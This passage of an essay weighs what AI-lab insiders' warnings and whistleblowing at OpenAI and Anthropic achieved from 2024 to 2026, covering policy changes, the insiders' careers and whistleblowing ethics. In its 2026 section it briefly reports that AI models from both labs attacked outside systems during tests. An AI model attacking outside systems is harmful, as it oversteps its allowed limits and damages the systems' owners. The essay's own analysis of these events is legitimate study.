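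The former employees' brief can't have changed OpenAI's plan through the court, because the judge rejected it, but it may have helped in other ways. Several former employees also signed an open letter that April to the two attorneys general, who could block the plan. However, the attorneys general were legally required to examine the plan anyway, Musk was already fighting it, and OpenAI's announcement didn't mention its former staff. The insiders probably made it harder for the attorneys general to approve the original plan quietly, but nobody outside those negotiations can say how much difference this made.

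| Change | Link to the insiders | Other likely causes | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release from exit agreements | Came within a week of Vox's first article and reversed the practice it described | The contracts may have been illegal | Strong |
| OpenAI's hotline | Followed the crisis that Murati's and Sutskever's complaints began | WilmerHale's review and the new board | Indirect |
| SB 53's whistleblower provisions | California's expert report cited the open letter | Wiener's earlier work; similar laws in other industries | Moderate |
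| Federal whistleblower bill | Grassley says that AI whistleblowers came to him | His long interest in the subject | Strong, but the bill is not law |
| The nonprofit's control of OpenAI | A brief to the court and a letter to the attorneys general | The attorneys general's own duties; Musk's lawsuit | Weak to moderate |

### What did not change

Most of the changes in the table made it easier for insiders to complain, but much less is known to have changed in what they complained about. OpenAI closed both Leike's team and the AGI Readiness team, and there is no public sign that it ever kept the 20% pledge as Leike's team understood it. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company fixed the security weaknesses Saunders described, or whether later models had longer safety tests than GPT-4o.

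How much a company stood to lose seems to explain much of this. A company loses almost nothing by dropping a contract clause, and keeping it after Vox's articles would have hurt recruitment. OpenAI could lose its lead over Google by giving a fifth of its chips to safety research or delaying a launch by a month. Documents matter too, since OpenAI could hardly deny the wording of its own exit papers. In 2024, an insider with documents and a request that was easy to grant had a real chance of success, while one who wanted a company to slow down had very little.

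SB 53 may change this a little, because officials can enforce the safety plan a lab publishes and employees can report when the lab breaks it. But the lab writes the plan, and if it promises only what it would have done anyway, staff will have nothing to report.

### What became of the people

The insiders who spoke publicly have mostly done well. Leike moved to Anthropic within weeks of leaving OpenAI, Saunders and Ziegler also work there, and Sutskever founded the AI company Safe Superintelligence. Kokotajlo runs the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, and *Time* named him among the most influential people in AI in 2024. Aschenbrenner was dismissed and now runs a large investment fund.

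The researchers who gave warnings fared much better than the whistleblowers in Bouville's figures, probably because AI researchers were scarce and a competing lab was glad to hire them. Anthropic in particular could point to its hiring of OpenAI's critics as evidence that it took safety seriously. An employee in human resources or security, or one whose visa depended on the job, couldn't count on such offers.

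People who worked on other problems at other technology companies had a harder time than the AI insiders. The San Francisco Public Press contrasts the insiders with whistleblowers at Meta, who accused the company of profiting from political propaganda and of courting the Chinese government. Those whistleblowers endured years of unemployment and financial hardship despite wide press coverage. Margaret Mitchell, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team until Google fired her, told the Senate in September 2024 that a whistleblower is alone against a rich company whose lawyers are waiting for the smallest mistake. She had protested the dismissal of her colleague Timnit Gebru and feared she would never work in technology again.

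The successful careers are also a biased sample. Many insiders spoke anonymously, so no one can check how they fared. An employee who complained, lost the job and signed a confidential settlement would not appear in any list of prominent insiders. It is fair to conclude that well-known researchers could speak out with less personal harm than most whistleblowers suffer. That strengthens their duty to speak under De George's textbook, but a junior employee can learn very little from their experience about the risks of doing the same.

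The public was also worse off, because the most worried people left OpenAI and could no longer object to a decision there before it was final. Some of them continued their research elsewhere, so the field lost less than the company did. But those who stayed at OpenAI had fewer allies and, after Aschenbrenner's dismissal, more reason to be cautious.

### The warnings of 2026

If the earlier warnings had a lasting effect, speaking up should have been easier by 2026, and there should have been less to warn about. The evidence on the first point is mixed. In January, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch she considered risky and raising child safety concerns. The company said her departure was unrelated to those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denied. Sayidali and colleagues observe that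 almost nobody can prove such a firing was retaliation. Almost nobody outside the company can rule it out either, so the timing justifies only an investigation.

Anthropic's staff could evidently say a great deal. Jacob Coxon resigned in September after three years researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that "neither company is acting responsibly" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped how much was at stake, while Anthropic's understood the risks but were racing to build superintelligence first because they trusted no competitor to do it responsibly.

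Two senior colleagues who still worked at Anthropic publicly supported parts of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science work, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and wrote that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another of its safety teams, wrote that more senior employees were more worried. In June 2024, Nanda was the only current lab employee to sign the open letter by name. Nolan reports that two years later, more than 1,300 frontier lab employees signed a letter asking for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development.

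The insiders of 2024 probably deserve some credit for this. They had shown that researchers could criticise a lab and keep their careers, and they had forced OpenAI to stop threatening people's shares. But AI had become much more capable, and models from both companies had attacked outside systems during tests. Those incidents would have alarmed many employees even if nobody had spoken out in 2024. A letter with 1,300 signatures is also far safer to sign than one with 13, because a company can't easily punish so many people.

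The warnings fell well short of what the insiders wanted. OpenAI and Anthropic did pause some training while they investigated the incidents, which Nolan attributes partly to the growing concern. But OpenAI said it had begun training a much more powerful model on 28 August, so the pause was hardly the slowdown that staff had asked for. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in October, and in November Axios reported that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic no longer believed their strongest internal models could be safely released. The problems that Leike named in 2024 were evidently still there, though the labs might have been more careless without the warnings.

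### Whether a warning can be justified though it failed

Bouville holds that whistleblowing was the wrong decision if it achieved nothing. If so, most of the warnings about AI safety itself were mistakes, and an insider could learn only years later whether speaking out was right. De George's criteria avoid this problem because they require a prospect of success rather than actual success, and they require it only for whistleblowing to be a duty.

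Davis goes further. He bases the duty to blow the whistle on complicity, so it holds even for someone who expects to fail. On this view, Leike's statement achieved something on the day he made it, whatever OpenAI did next, because he stopped helping to keep up a false impression.

Davis's argument works best when a disclosure does little harm to other people, as was true of Leike's. An insider who reveals details of a security flaw, knowing that the company won't fix it, stops being complicit but also helps a thief. When a disclosure could hurt strangers, its chance of doing some good has to count, whatever the insider's part in the wrong.

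Warnings may also be better judged together than one at a time. If ten insiders each had an independent 10% chance of prompting a new law (an invented figure), the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 65%. If all ten stayed silent because each would probably fail, there would almost certainly be no law. In practice the chances are not independent, because an early warning makes later ones more credible. Early warnings are therefore worth more than their immediate results suggest. The open letter produced no law in 2024, but the California report cited it a year later.

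Without a limit, this reasoning would excuse any futile gesture as a contribution to some future success. A reasonable limit is that the insider should add something the next person can use, such as a fact, a date or the name of a record. The public learned less about Anthropic from Coxon's resignation than from Hubinger's reply, because Hubinger said who had no plan and what the plan was needed for.
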